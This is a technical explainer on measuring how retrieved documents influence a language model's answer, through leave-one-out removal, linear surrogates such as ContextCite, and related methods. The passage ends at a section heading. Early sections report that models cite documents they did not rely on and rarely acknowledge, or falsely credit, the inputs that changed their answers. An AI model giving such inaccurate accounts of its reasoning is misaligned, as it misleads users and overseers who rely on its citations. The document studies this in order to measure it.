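# Estimating the effect of retrieved documents on a language model's answer by removing them: leave-one-out, linear surrogates and Shapley values

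## Retrieved documents, generated answers and the question of influence

Context attribution is the task of measuring how much each part of a language model's input influenced a given answer. It matters most for systems that look things up before they answer. A language model alone can draw only on its in-weight knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step in which a retriever picks a few documents that look relevant to the question. The language model then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) splits this writing stage into two operations. The system joins the question and the documents, most relevant first, into one sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The model then extends the sequence one token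 at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) explain in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that RAG can make answers more accurate, especially on tasks that need up-to-date or specialised knowledge, and that the answers often carry inline citations that a reader can check.

### What the answer does not show

Nothing in the finished text marks where a token came from. If a model is given a document with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and asked for the capital of Germany, it will answer Berlin, but it will very probably give the same answer without the document. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that when a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, an answer from memory and an answer from the document can be indistinguishable.

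Search assistants leave many of the relevant pages they visit uncited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that commercial search assistants gave in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited roughly ten relevant pages per query and cited three to four. An uncited page may have had no effect on the answer, so this gap does not prove that the citations omit pages that influenced it.

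The opposite error, citing a document that played no part in the answer, is harder to spot. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the statement also depended causally on the document. A model that answers "Berlin" from memory and then finds a passage that agrees is doing what they call post-rationalization. Its citation is correct but unfaithful, and looks the same to a reader as a faithful one.

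Wallat and colleagues put the share of such citations at up to 57%. A later reproduction on a smaller model, with a control that the original lacked, found a much lower share. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four consecutive words from a model's own answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. With the copied words in place, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on a web-based one. This is good evidence that surface wording can steer a citation, but weaker evidence about the original citations, because the altered passage now contains some of the claim's words.

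Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models' answers came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a value, typically a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original date, rather than the false one in the passages, had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate depends on how far the false date is from the original. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as for the other claims. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying which claims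 came from memory.

One could also ask the model what influenced its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven frontier models, using suggestions from a user rather than retrieved documents. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, acknowledged 71% and 55% of such suggestions, but also credited 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

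Such reports aren't arbitrary, though. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model answer, then edited its cache (the stored intermediate results that later tokens draw on) before asking it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In their main task, removing or replacing the document at that stage never changed the report, but transplanting the cached state of the question and answer from another run changed it every time. So the report depends on something left over from the answering process. The experiments don't show whether that trace reflects the model's use of the document or only the presence of a supporting document.

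### Support and influence

Whether a document supports an answer is a separate question from whether it caused the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms now in use, corroborative attribution for support and contributive attribution for causation. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a source with that of a statement, for instance by looking for an exact match, a valid paraphrase or a logical entailment. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the same documents would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

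Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the output, which requires a counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, where the counterfactual is a model trained without the source. In an appendix, they suggested a version for prompts, where the counterfactual is the output the model would have produced without the source in its prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on the prompt version, and most later researchers in context attribution have had to take a position on it.

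Corroborative and contributive methods give different results when a model misreads a document. Suppose a retrieved page reads "The museum closed in 1994 and reopened in 1996", and the model answers that the museum reopened in 1994. A corroborative method finds nothing, because no document supports the claim. A contributive method should return the misread sentence, since the model would be unlikely to have produced 1994 without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this case to argue for the contributive notion, because someone who wants to correct the error needs to find the misread passage. In the Berlin case, the document corroborates the answer but may have contributed almost nothing to it.

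Influence in this sense means that the answer depends on the document, which is a narrower condition than the model using the document. Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that their removal test counts information as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

### Scoring an answer that already exists

A source is the unit of context that is removed and scored. Here it is a retrieved document, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues work mostly with sentences. An ablation is a run of the model with one or more sources missing. An ablation vector *v* has a 1 for each source kept and a 0 for each source removed. With four documents A, B, C and D, the vector (1, 0, 1, 1) removes B and keeps the rest, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such vectors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of the removed sources, but note that a placeholder could be used instead.

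The quantity of interest is

*f*(*v*) = the probability of the original answer, given the question and only the sources that *v* keeps.

The answer in this definition is fixed. The model wrote it once, with all documents present, and nobody asks it to write another. Instead one feeds in the shortened prompt followed by the old answer and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

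*p*(answer) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2, given token 1) × *p*(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684, the product of the three. If removing a document lowers the first token's probability to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the answer's probability falls to 0.228, a third of its original value. These products become tiny for long answers, so most methods use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the natural logarithm of the answer's probability drops by about 1.1, all of it from the first token.

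To apply the same arithmetic to a single statement in a longer answer, one multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. If an earlier sentence already reveals the fact, the model can get it from there, and removing the document may lower the later statement's probability very little.

Scoring a fixed answer also ties the result to its exact wording. If removing documents leads the model to give the same answer in different words, *f*(*v*) falls, just as it does when the content of the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by sampling fresh answers. They withhold a piece of information, generate four new answers, and call the piece influential if the original answer agreed with it and at most one of the new answers does. This measures content rather than wording, but on a much coarser scale.

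### Four documents

We can compare the methods using one small invented example. Documents A, B and C each contain the right answer to a question. Document D is a distractor, meaning that it is related to the question but does not contain the answer. It makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer.

The model's behaviour is easiest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. Log-odds of 0 mean even chances, and positive values mean that the right answer is more likely than not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use this scale, because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. In the example, the log-odds *g* of the right answer start at −2, rise by 4 if at least one of A, B and C is present, and fall by 2 if D is present. A second or third copy of the right answer adds nothing, so the sixteen ablation vectors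 reduce to four cases.

| Any of A, B, C present? | D present? | Ablation vectors | Log-odds *g* | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 7 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 1 | −4 | 0.02 |

The full set of documents falls in the second row, so the system as it runs is right half the time.

Removing D always adds 2 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 0.38 when a good document is present (from 0.50 to 0.88) and by only 0.10 when none is (from 0.02 to 0.12). Whether D's effect looks constant therefore depends partly on the scale, which matters when comparing methods that report their scores in different units.

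The starting value of −2 represents the model's in-weight knowledge, which gives it the right answer 12% of the time with no documents. A model that starts at +6 is right 99.8% of the time with no documents, so the same document containing the answer can raise that probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) concludes more generally that an attribution score depends on both the context and the model, and that in-weight knowledge can mask the effect of a piece of context.

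A document's score also depends on which answer is being explained. Suppose the model can give only two answers, the right one and the wrong one that D suggests. The log-odds of the wrong answer are then −*g*, so every effect changes sign. D lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2 and raises those of the wrong answer by 2. With the full set of documents, the two answers are equally likely, so two users who ask the same question may get different answers and opposite scores for the same document, and both scores would be correct.

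Attribution methods usually score documents by their influence on whatever answer the user saw. *MaxShapley* (2025), which presents a method for sharing credit among the sources of a generated answer, states that its scores explain the displayed answer, not the reference answer in the dataset. A high score therefore doesn't indicate quality, and when the answer is wrong, the highest-scored document may well be the one that caused the error. If there are more than two possible answers, a document's effects on the right answer and on a given wrong answer need not be equal and opposite, because the probability it takes from the right answer may be spread over several wrong ones.

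There is more than one reasonable way to turn the sixteen values of *g* into one score per document. Leave-one-out scoring measures A's contribution to the right answer by removing A from the full set. The change here is zero, because B and C are still present. A linear model fitted to random removals estimates how much A contributes in a typical subset, where B and C may or may not be present. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, adds the documents one at a time, credits A with the change that occurs when it is added, and averages that change over all 24 possible orders.

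## Removing one document at a time

Leave-one-out (LOO) scoring measures how much the probability of the original answer falls when one document is missing and all the others are in place. For an answer *R* to a question *Q*, the score of document *i* is

LOO(*i*) = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, all documents) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, all documents except *i*).

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, treat this difference as the standard that cheaper methods should reproduce. It takes one scoring pass for the full prompt and one more for each document, so *n* documents need *n* + 1 passes:

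1. Score the old answer with all *n* documents in the prompt, which gives its log-probability.
2. Take out document 1, leave the others in their order, and score the same answer again. The first log-probability minus the second is the score of document 1.
3. Put document 1 back, take out document 2, and continue to document *n*.

The passes don't depend on one another, so they can run side by side, and there are several ways to make them cheaper.

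With natural logarithms, a score of *s* means removing the document divides the answer's probability by e^*s*. Removing a document with a score of 0.69 halves the probability, and removing one with a score of 2.3 cuts it to a tenth. A negative score means the answer becomes more probable without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant to a statement if removing it changes the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. On a summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset, typically only a handful of sources met this threshold, even when the context contained many.

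In the four-document example, we can use the log-odds *g* of the right answer instead of its log-probability. With all four documents present, *g* is 0.

| Removed | *g* before | *g* after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A, B and C together | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The distractor, D, gets a negative score, which is sensible because it lowers the probability of the right answer. The three documents that contain the answer each score zero, although removing all three reduces that probability from 0.50 to 0.02.

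### Why duplicates hide each other

LOO removes only one document at a time, so whichever of A, B and C it removes, the other two still supply the answer. LOO measures only whether a document is necessary, and none of the three is, because any one of them is enough.

A's score therefore depends on what else the retriever found. If it had returned only A and D, removing A would have lowered the log-odds from 0 to −4, and A would have scored 4. Adding one copy of A to the prompt lowers that score to 0. With a real model, a second copy may make the model somewhat more confident, in which case each copy keeps a small positive score.

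Irrelevant documents also score 0. Suppose the retriever adds a fifth document, E, which has no effect in any combination. Shortening the prompt by deleting every document that scores 0 would remove E, which does no harm, but it would also remove every copy of the answer. When documents depend on each other, leave-one-out instead overstates their effect. If the answer needs two documents together, each document's score equals the effect of the pair, so the two scores add up to twice that effect.

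This problem matters because retrieved documents often repeat each other. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, point out that the collections real systems search, such as financial reports, legal codes and patents, are highly redundant. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, counted copies in two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. One of them, MMDocRAG, supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question. For 52% of the questions, at least two candidates each supplied the same required fact. In the other, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the test questions had a copy of a required fact outside the place the benchmark marks as the evidence. A language model identified the copies, and two human reviewers who rechecked a sample found some it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher. Copies were common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) and rare in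 tutorial slides (4%).

Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies affect removal experiments. They took questions that a model answered correctly and whose evidence had a copy in the input, and masked only the marked place. Qwen3-4B, a text model, still gave the right answer in 76% of cases. When they also masked every known copy, this fell to 20%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also handles images, the figures were 86% and 31%. So for more than half of these two models' answers, removing one place made a fact look unimportant even though the answer depended on it. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol (94% and 53%) are harder to interpret. About half of its answers stayed correct even with every known copy masked, perhaps because the model already knew them or because the annotators had missed a copy. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the control questions, where the fact appeared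 in only one place, gave the expected result. Masking that place left 11% to 33% of the answers correct.

Some systems use a single removal as a safety check. EVICT, described by Yuan and colleagues, masks the region that a model cites, asks the question again, and withholds the answer if it hasn't changed. Its developers list duplicated evidence as a case where the check fails. If the document contains a second copy of the evidence, the model could repeat its answer from that copy, and EVICT would withhold an answer that the document fully supports.

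Removing the copies together solves this problem. A leave-*k*-out score is the same difference as before, but with *k* documents removed instead of one. A, B and C score 4 as a group, while their separate scores add up to 0. A gap like this is a sign that the documents duplicate or depend on each other.

Choosing which groups to remove is difficult because trying them all soon takes too much computation. Ten documents form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and there are 1,023 ways to remove at least one document. Yuan and colleagues searched for copies automatically and masked the ones they found, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one place and masking all the annotated places. A cruder rule, which matched key strings without checking the matches, reduced the share of surviving answers at least as much. However, it masked three times the area, so some of its effect may come from masking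 unrelated content.

Liu and colleagues report a seemingly more reassuring result on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, as would be expected if sentences within a paragraph rarely repeat each other. This is weak evidence about documents that a retriever picked because they all match the same question.

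Removing a group shows that the answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model used. More removals wouldn't help. A model that takes the answer from A whenever A is present, and uses B or C only when A is absent, would produce the same sixteen values of *g* as a model that draws on all three equally.

### How to take a document out

The formula does not specify how to remove document *i* from the prompt. ContextCite deletes the document's tokens, which moves every later document forward. If A, B, C and D have 200 tokens each, deleting B moves the start of C from position 401 to position 201 and puts it directly after A. Deleting D moves only the question, if the question comes last. An early document's score therefore includes the effect of shifting everything after it, while the last document's score includes almost none of this effect. If the documents are numbered,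 deleting B also means that the numbering skips from 1 to 3 or C gets a new number.

Removing a document also shortens the prompt, which can itself improve the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that language models often use information poorly when it is buried in a long context. On two question-answering datasets, they improved a model's answers by keeping only the sentences with the highest attribution scores. An irrelevant document can therefore get a negative score just because it makes the prompt longer.

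Replacing the document with a placeholder, such as "document removed", keeps the order and numbering of the other documents. It also keeps their positions, but only if the placeholder is as long as the document it replaces. The placeholder also shows the model that a document is missing, which may affect the answer. An unrelated document of the same length would avoid this, but the score would then compare the original document with another document rather than with no document.

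For single words, the usual placeholder is a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses one to blank out "green" in "He is a green hand". It argues that a mask token avoids the artificial signals introduced by the common alternatives, a vector of zeros or an average over many inputs. This is doubtful for models that generate text, because Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report in *ICE* that masking gives degenerate outputs in them. They remove words in other ways.

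Attention masking leaves the document's text in place but blocks the model's access to it. A transformer, the design behind current language models, builds its representation of each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights determine how much comes from each, and a mask sets the weights on the removed document's tokens to zero. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) mask sources in every layer and every attention head (the parallel units that each compute their own weights). They use the measured effects to train AT2, which predicts removal effects from attention weights.

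Masking document B lets the remaining documents keep their positions. The mask must stop later documents, as well as the answer, from attending to B. Otherwise, a later document's stored representation may contain some of B's content, which the answer can then use. Attention masking also requires control over the model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through an API (an interface that accepts prompts and returns outputs).

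### Prompts unlike the training data

Removing a document by any method produces a prompt that nobody wrote. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the fullest version of an old objection to this. A model has not learned how to handle inputs unlike its training data, so its output on them may depend on accidents such as its random initial weights. The paper's example is a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, one replaces it with a mask token and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. But the training data contained no mask tokens, so the classifier never learned how to make the second prediction.

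Hase and colleagues object that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, when a score of this kind partly reflects something else. They don't dispute that the replacement caused the change in output.

The objection that deletion produces unusual inputs is much weaker for whole documents. A retrieval system often has to answer from three documents instead of four, because a search found fewer matches or an engineer changed a setting, so a prompt without document B is ordinary. Deleting a single word can leave text that hardly anyone would write, such as "He is a hand". Deleting a sentence is an intermediate case, since it can leave "It reopened in 1996" without the sentence that names the museum. The objection gets stronger as more documents are removed. A prompt with an instruction to answer from the documents below but no documents is unusual, as is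 a prompt with two documents for a model whose training examples always had ten.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the choice of removal method matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to classify text, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. Because they removed the same tokens for each method, any difference in accuracy came from the method itself. Accuracy fell least with attention masking and mask tokens. Deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than attention masking did, and replacing them with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Mask tokens may not work as well in generative models, because BERT and RoBERTa learned language by filling in masked words and most generative models did not.

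Hase and colleagues then retrained BERT on inputs with missing tokens, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. This suggests that the unfamiliarity of such inputs had caused most of the differences. The result also supports the defence of document removal, at least for models trained on prompts with varying numbers of documents.

Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infill, which replaces the removed tokens with tokens from other texts. They used seven generative models with up to 8 billion parameters to test whether the tokens with the highest attention weights matter to a model's prediction. They kept the top 20% of tokens, removed the rest, and compared the result with 50 random choices of 20%. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, switching from deletion to infill changed whether the attention-based choice beat 55% of the random ones, which was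 their threshold. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the attention-based choice beat 86% of the random ones under deletion and 43% under infill. For Qwen on the same task, the figure was 77% under both.

Neither study removed whole documents. Dropping one document out of ten removes much less than dropping four fifths of a text, so the gaps between removal methods are probably smaller for documents, but these results don't show how large they are. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using more than one removal method and treating the gap between the results as a measure of uncertainty. For LOO with ten documents, a second method adds ten passes.

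### How to measure the change

A LOO score also depends on whether one measures the answer's probability, log-probability or log-odds. All three rank the documents in the same order, because they rise and fall together and LOO compares every document's removal with the same value, the one for the full set. The sizes of the scores do differ, which matters when one adds scores, averages them over different sets of documents or compares them across answers.

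Suppose removing a document lowers the answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.99. The log-probability falls by only 0.009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3, because the odds drop from 999 to 1 to 99 to 1. Log-odds are therefore far more sensitive than log-probability when the answer is almost certain. The two scales are almost identical for long answers, whose probability *p* is so small that 1 − *p* is practically 1.

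D's scores in log-probability are −0.57 for the right answer and +1.43 for the wrong one, but in log-odds the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Because log-probabilities are summed over the answer's tokens, longer answers tend to get larger scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) divides the sum by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare but shrinks the measured effect on any single fact. A drop of 1.1 in one token's log-probability averages 0.37 per token in a three-token answer, but only 0.04 in a thirty-token sentence.

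Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, measure something different. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including all those that don't appear in the answer. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence of the context at a time and compares these whole distributions. If *P* is the distribution with the full context and *Q* the distribution without the sentence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

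JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

Here KL(*P* ‖ *M*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*M*) over all tokens. Using the average *M* instead of *Q* prevents very large values when a token is fairly likely under *P* but has almost no chance under *Q*. Each position in the answer contributes between 0 bits (identical distributions) and 1 bit (no overlap), and the sentence's score is the total over all positions. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "A mosquito has two wings", and the word "two" contributes the most. The method needs the same number of passes as LOO.

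A divergence has no sign, however, so it doesn't show whether a document helped or hurt an answer. In the four-document example, removing D changes the probabilities of the right and wrong answers from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.88 and 0.12. The divergence is 0.13 bits whichever answer one is explaining. A divergence also depends on the probabilities of tokens outside the answer. If the probability of the answer's token stays at 0.6 while the most likely alternative changes from one word to another, the answer's log-probability is unchanged but the divergence is above zero.

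Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the methods they compared it with. They measure accuracy by how often the top-scored sentence is one that the dataset marks as evidence. This tests corroboration, and a method can pass on a question that the model answered from memory. The main comparison was with ContextCite and two methods that use the model's internals. It did not include the plain drop in log-probability, so the result doesn't show how much the divergence adds.

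They also suggest that if every sentence scores close to zero, say below 0.02 bits, the model either answered from memory or had only irrelevant passages. This rule fails when passages duplicate each other. If we drop D from the example, A, B and C each score exactly zero, yet together they raise the probability of the right answer from 0.12 to 0.88.

### When the model returns no probabilities

All of these scores require the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, computed LOO scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through their APIs, and for eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models don't give users log-probabilities.

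An API that does return log-probabilities usually gives them only for the few most probable tokens at each position. That is enough for a yes-or-no question. The model computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary. An outside user can't see that sum, but it cancels out in the log-odds between the two answers, log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no). Longer answers are harder because a removal can push one of the answer's tokens off the list, which leaves its probability unknown. Chlenski and colleagues expect many more such gaps in open-ended tasks.

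One could instead score the closed model's answer with an open model. Chlenski and colleagues measured how well open and closed models agree on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by removing one sentence of the prompt at a time. For the typical pair of an open and a closed model, the open model's log-odds for the answers explained 67% of the variation in the closed model's log-odds, but its LOO scores explained only 40% of the variation in the closed model's LOO scores. An open model can therefore be a fair guide to what a closed model will answer but a much poorer guide to which sentences affected the answer.

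If only the model's text is available, the remaining option is to generate a new answer after each removal and compare it with the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* does this with measures of text similarity, or with a second model that estimates whether one text entails another. The choice matters for short factual answers such as "The museum reopened in 1994" and "The museum reopened in 1996". Their wording is almost identical, so a similarity measure may show little change, while an entailment model should classify neither as following from the other. An answer that merely omits a detail follows from the original but doesn't entail it, so one may want to test entailment in both directions.

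Sampling new answers also adds randomness. With all four documents in the example, the system is right half the time. If we remove A and sample one new answer, it will disagree with the original half the time, even though the removal changed nothing. Averaging over several samples reduces this noise slowly. Removing D raises the true share of right answers by 0.38, but an estimate from four answers with D and four without has a standard error of 0.30. Reducing that to 0.06 takes 100 answers of each kind. A cut-off like the one Zhou and colleagues use flags a document when at most one of four new answers agrees with the original. If each new answer has an even chance of agreeing, this cut-off would flag a document with no effect 31% of the time. The risk is much smaller for answers that the model gives almost every time.

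Always choosing the most probable token removes this noise but hides gradual effects. With two possible answers, a drop in the preferred answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves the output unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate model on a closed model's prompts and responses to predict which sentences of a prompt matter for a given sentence of the response. They call this observational attribution, as opposed to causal modelling. During training, they can also mask some sentences in the prompts and use the closed model's new responses, a step they found optional on standard benchmarks. Once trained, the predictor runs without querying the closed model again, so its scores for a new prompt are estimates rather than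 measured effects of removal.

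## Fitting a linear model to random removals

Leave-one-out scoring always starts from the full set of documents, which is why it gives A, B and C a score of zero in the four-document example. An alternative is to remove many random combinations of documents, measure the answer's probability each time, and fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, that predicts the probability from which documents were kept. A linear surrogate has one weight per document, which serves as that document's score.

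### From LIME to ContextCite

The idea predates retrieval-augmented generation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trace it to LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 to explain a classifier's individual decisions. LIME sets some features of an input to zero, records the classifier's new score, repeats this many times and fits a sparse linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original, so the linear model describes the classifier's behaviour only near that input.

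In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues applied the same approach to training data. Their datamodels predict a model's output on one test example from the set of examples the model was trained on. Each measurement requires training a model on a different subset of the data, and all the subsets are the same size.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes parts of the prompt instead, so each measurement takes one run of an existing model. It keeps or drops each source with equal probability and, unlike LIME, counts all the resulting subsets equally. (Other ways of counting them are possible, and one of them yields Shapley values.)

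### The algorithm

ContextCite takes an answer that the model has already written from *d* sources and works as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each source to decide whether to keep it. The result is an ablation vector *v*, and all 2^*d* vectors are equally likely.
2. Run the model on the question and the kept sources, and read off the probability *f*(*v*) of the original answer.
3. Convert this probability to log-odds, *g*(*v*).
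4. Repeat the first three steps *n* times.
5. Fit the linear formula *ĝ*(*v*) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_*d* *v*_*d* to the *n* results with lasso regression.
6. Report *w*ᵢ as the score of source *i*.

Ordinary least squares would choose the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. The lasso adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and minimises

(1/2*n*) × (sum of the squared differences between *g* and *ĝ*) + λ × (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_*d*|).

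The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues set it to 0.01 throughout. The penalty does not apply to the intercept *b*, which is the prediction for an empty context.

Using log-odds avoids impossible predictions. In the four-document example, a linear formula fitted directly to the sixteen probabilities predicts a probability of 1.02 for the subset that has A, B and C but not D.

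ContextCite usually explains one statement at a time. Running the model on the whole answer gives the probability of every token, so ContextCite can reuse the same ablations for every statement and only has to repeat the regression. Scoring statements separately also makes the regression easier, because a ten-sentence summary may draw on thirty sentences of an article, while each summary sentence draws on three or four. However, a statement that follows from an earlier one, such as "He is 34 years old" after "He was born in 1990", may get no sources.

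### Why 32 removals can be enough for 98 sentences

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about January weather in Antarctica from a Wikipedia article with 98 sentences. The linear formula has 99 unknowns, but 32 ablations give only 32 equations. Infinitely many sets of weights fit those equations perfectly, so least squares doesn't give a unique answer. The lasso also penalises the total size of the weights, which makes most of them exactly zero.

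That is a good guess if only a few sentences matter. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest was 3.06. The weights are large because the log-odds add up over all the tokens of a long answer full of exact temperatures. Removing both sentences had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, as a linear formula assumes. Of the statements that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined, 95% had at most 11 relevant sentences in news articles and at most 6 in Wikipedia articles.

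They also give a theoretical reason. If *k* of the *d* sources matter and each source is removed with probability one half, the number of ablations that the lasso needs grows in proportion to *k* log *d*. Going from 98 sentences to 980 raises this number by only half, whereas doubling *k* doubles it. The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, and it gives only the rate of growth. The number 32 comes from their experiments.

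Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences on DROP, a dataset of questions that need counting or arithmetic over a passage. The linear formula predicted the effects of removing words less well than the effects of removing sentences. The researchers suggest this is because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and because words depend more on each other than sentences do.

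The linear model is much easier to fit when whole documents are removed, because there are fewer unknowns. With ten documents there are eleven, one weight per document and an intercept, so 32 ablations are enough for ordinary least squares. Five documents have exactly 32 subsets, so one could run them all instead of drawing at random.

### What the weights estimate

Suppose we run every subset once and fit the formula by least squares, without the lasso penalty. Across the 2^*d* subsets, whether source *i* is present is unrelated to whether any other source is present. In that case, the regression weight of source *i* depends only on *g* and *v*ᵢ, and equals their covariance divided by the variance of *v*ᵢ:

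*w*ᵢ = Cov(*g*, *v*ᵢ) / Var(*v*ᵢ).

Since *v*ᵢ is 1 in half of the subsets and 0 in the other half, its variance is ¼. The covariance is ¼ × (mean of *g* with source *i* − mean of *g* without it). The two quarters cancel, which leaves

*w*ᵢ = (mean of *g* over subsets with source *i*) − (mean of *g* over subsets without it).

Each subset without source *i* can be paired with the subset that adds only source *i*. The difference between the means with and without source *i* is therefore the average effect of adding it to a subset of the other sources, weighting every subset equally. This is the Banzhaf value, which was first used to measure voting power. ContextCite estimates it from a random sample of subsets, and the lasso penalty shrinks the estimates towards zero.

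In the four-document example, adding A raises the log-odds by 4 if B and C are both absent and by 0 otherwise. Both are absent in a quarter of the subsets, so A's weight is 1. B and C get the same weight. D always lowers the log-odds by 2, so its weight is −2, and the intercept is 0. Unlike leave-one-out, this method gives the three good documents positive scores.

The formula is still wrong about most subsets. With D removed, it compares with the true values as follows:

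| Copies of the answer kept | True log-odds | Predicted log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Keeping D lowers every number in the table by 2. The true values jump once and then stay level, a pattern that a straight line can't match. For the full set of documents, the formula predicts log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73, when the true probability is 0.50. For the empty set, it predicts a probability of 0.50, when the true probability is 0.12. Over the sixteen subsets, the variance of *g* is 2.75 and the mean squared error is 1, so the formula explains 64% of the variance. The share is that high partly because D's effect is perfectly linear; for A, B and C alone, it is only 43%.

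A's weight also depends on how many documents each ablation removes. If we kept each document with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, B and C would both be missing in only 1% of cases, and A's weight would be 0.04. As the probability approaches 1, the weight approaches A's leave-one-out score of 0. The weights at 0.5 and 0.9 are equally correct, but they describe A's effect in different prompts. At 0.5, the prompt contains about half the documents, while at 0.9 it is nearly complete and so closer to the prompt that produced the user's answer.

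Removing about half the sources also makes unusual text more common when the sources are sentences. To score "It reopened in 1996", leave-one-out removes only that sentence, so the score never depends on a prompt that keeps it without the sentence that names the museum. When a coin flip decides whether to keep each sentence, half of the ablations that keep "It reopened in 1996" lack the museum's name.

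### Duplicates in a small sample

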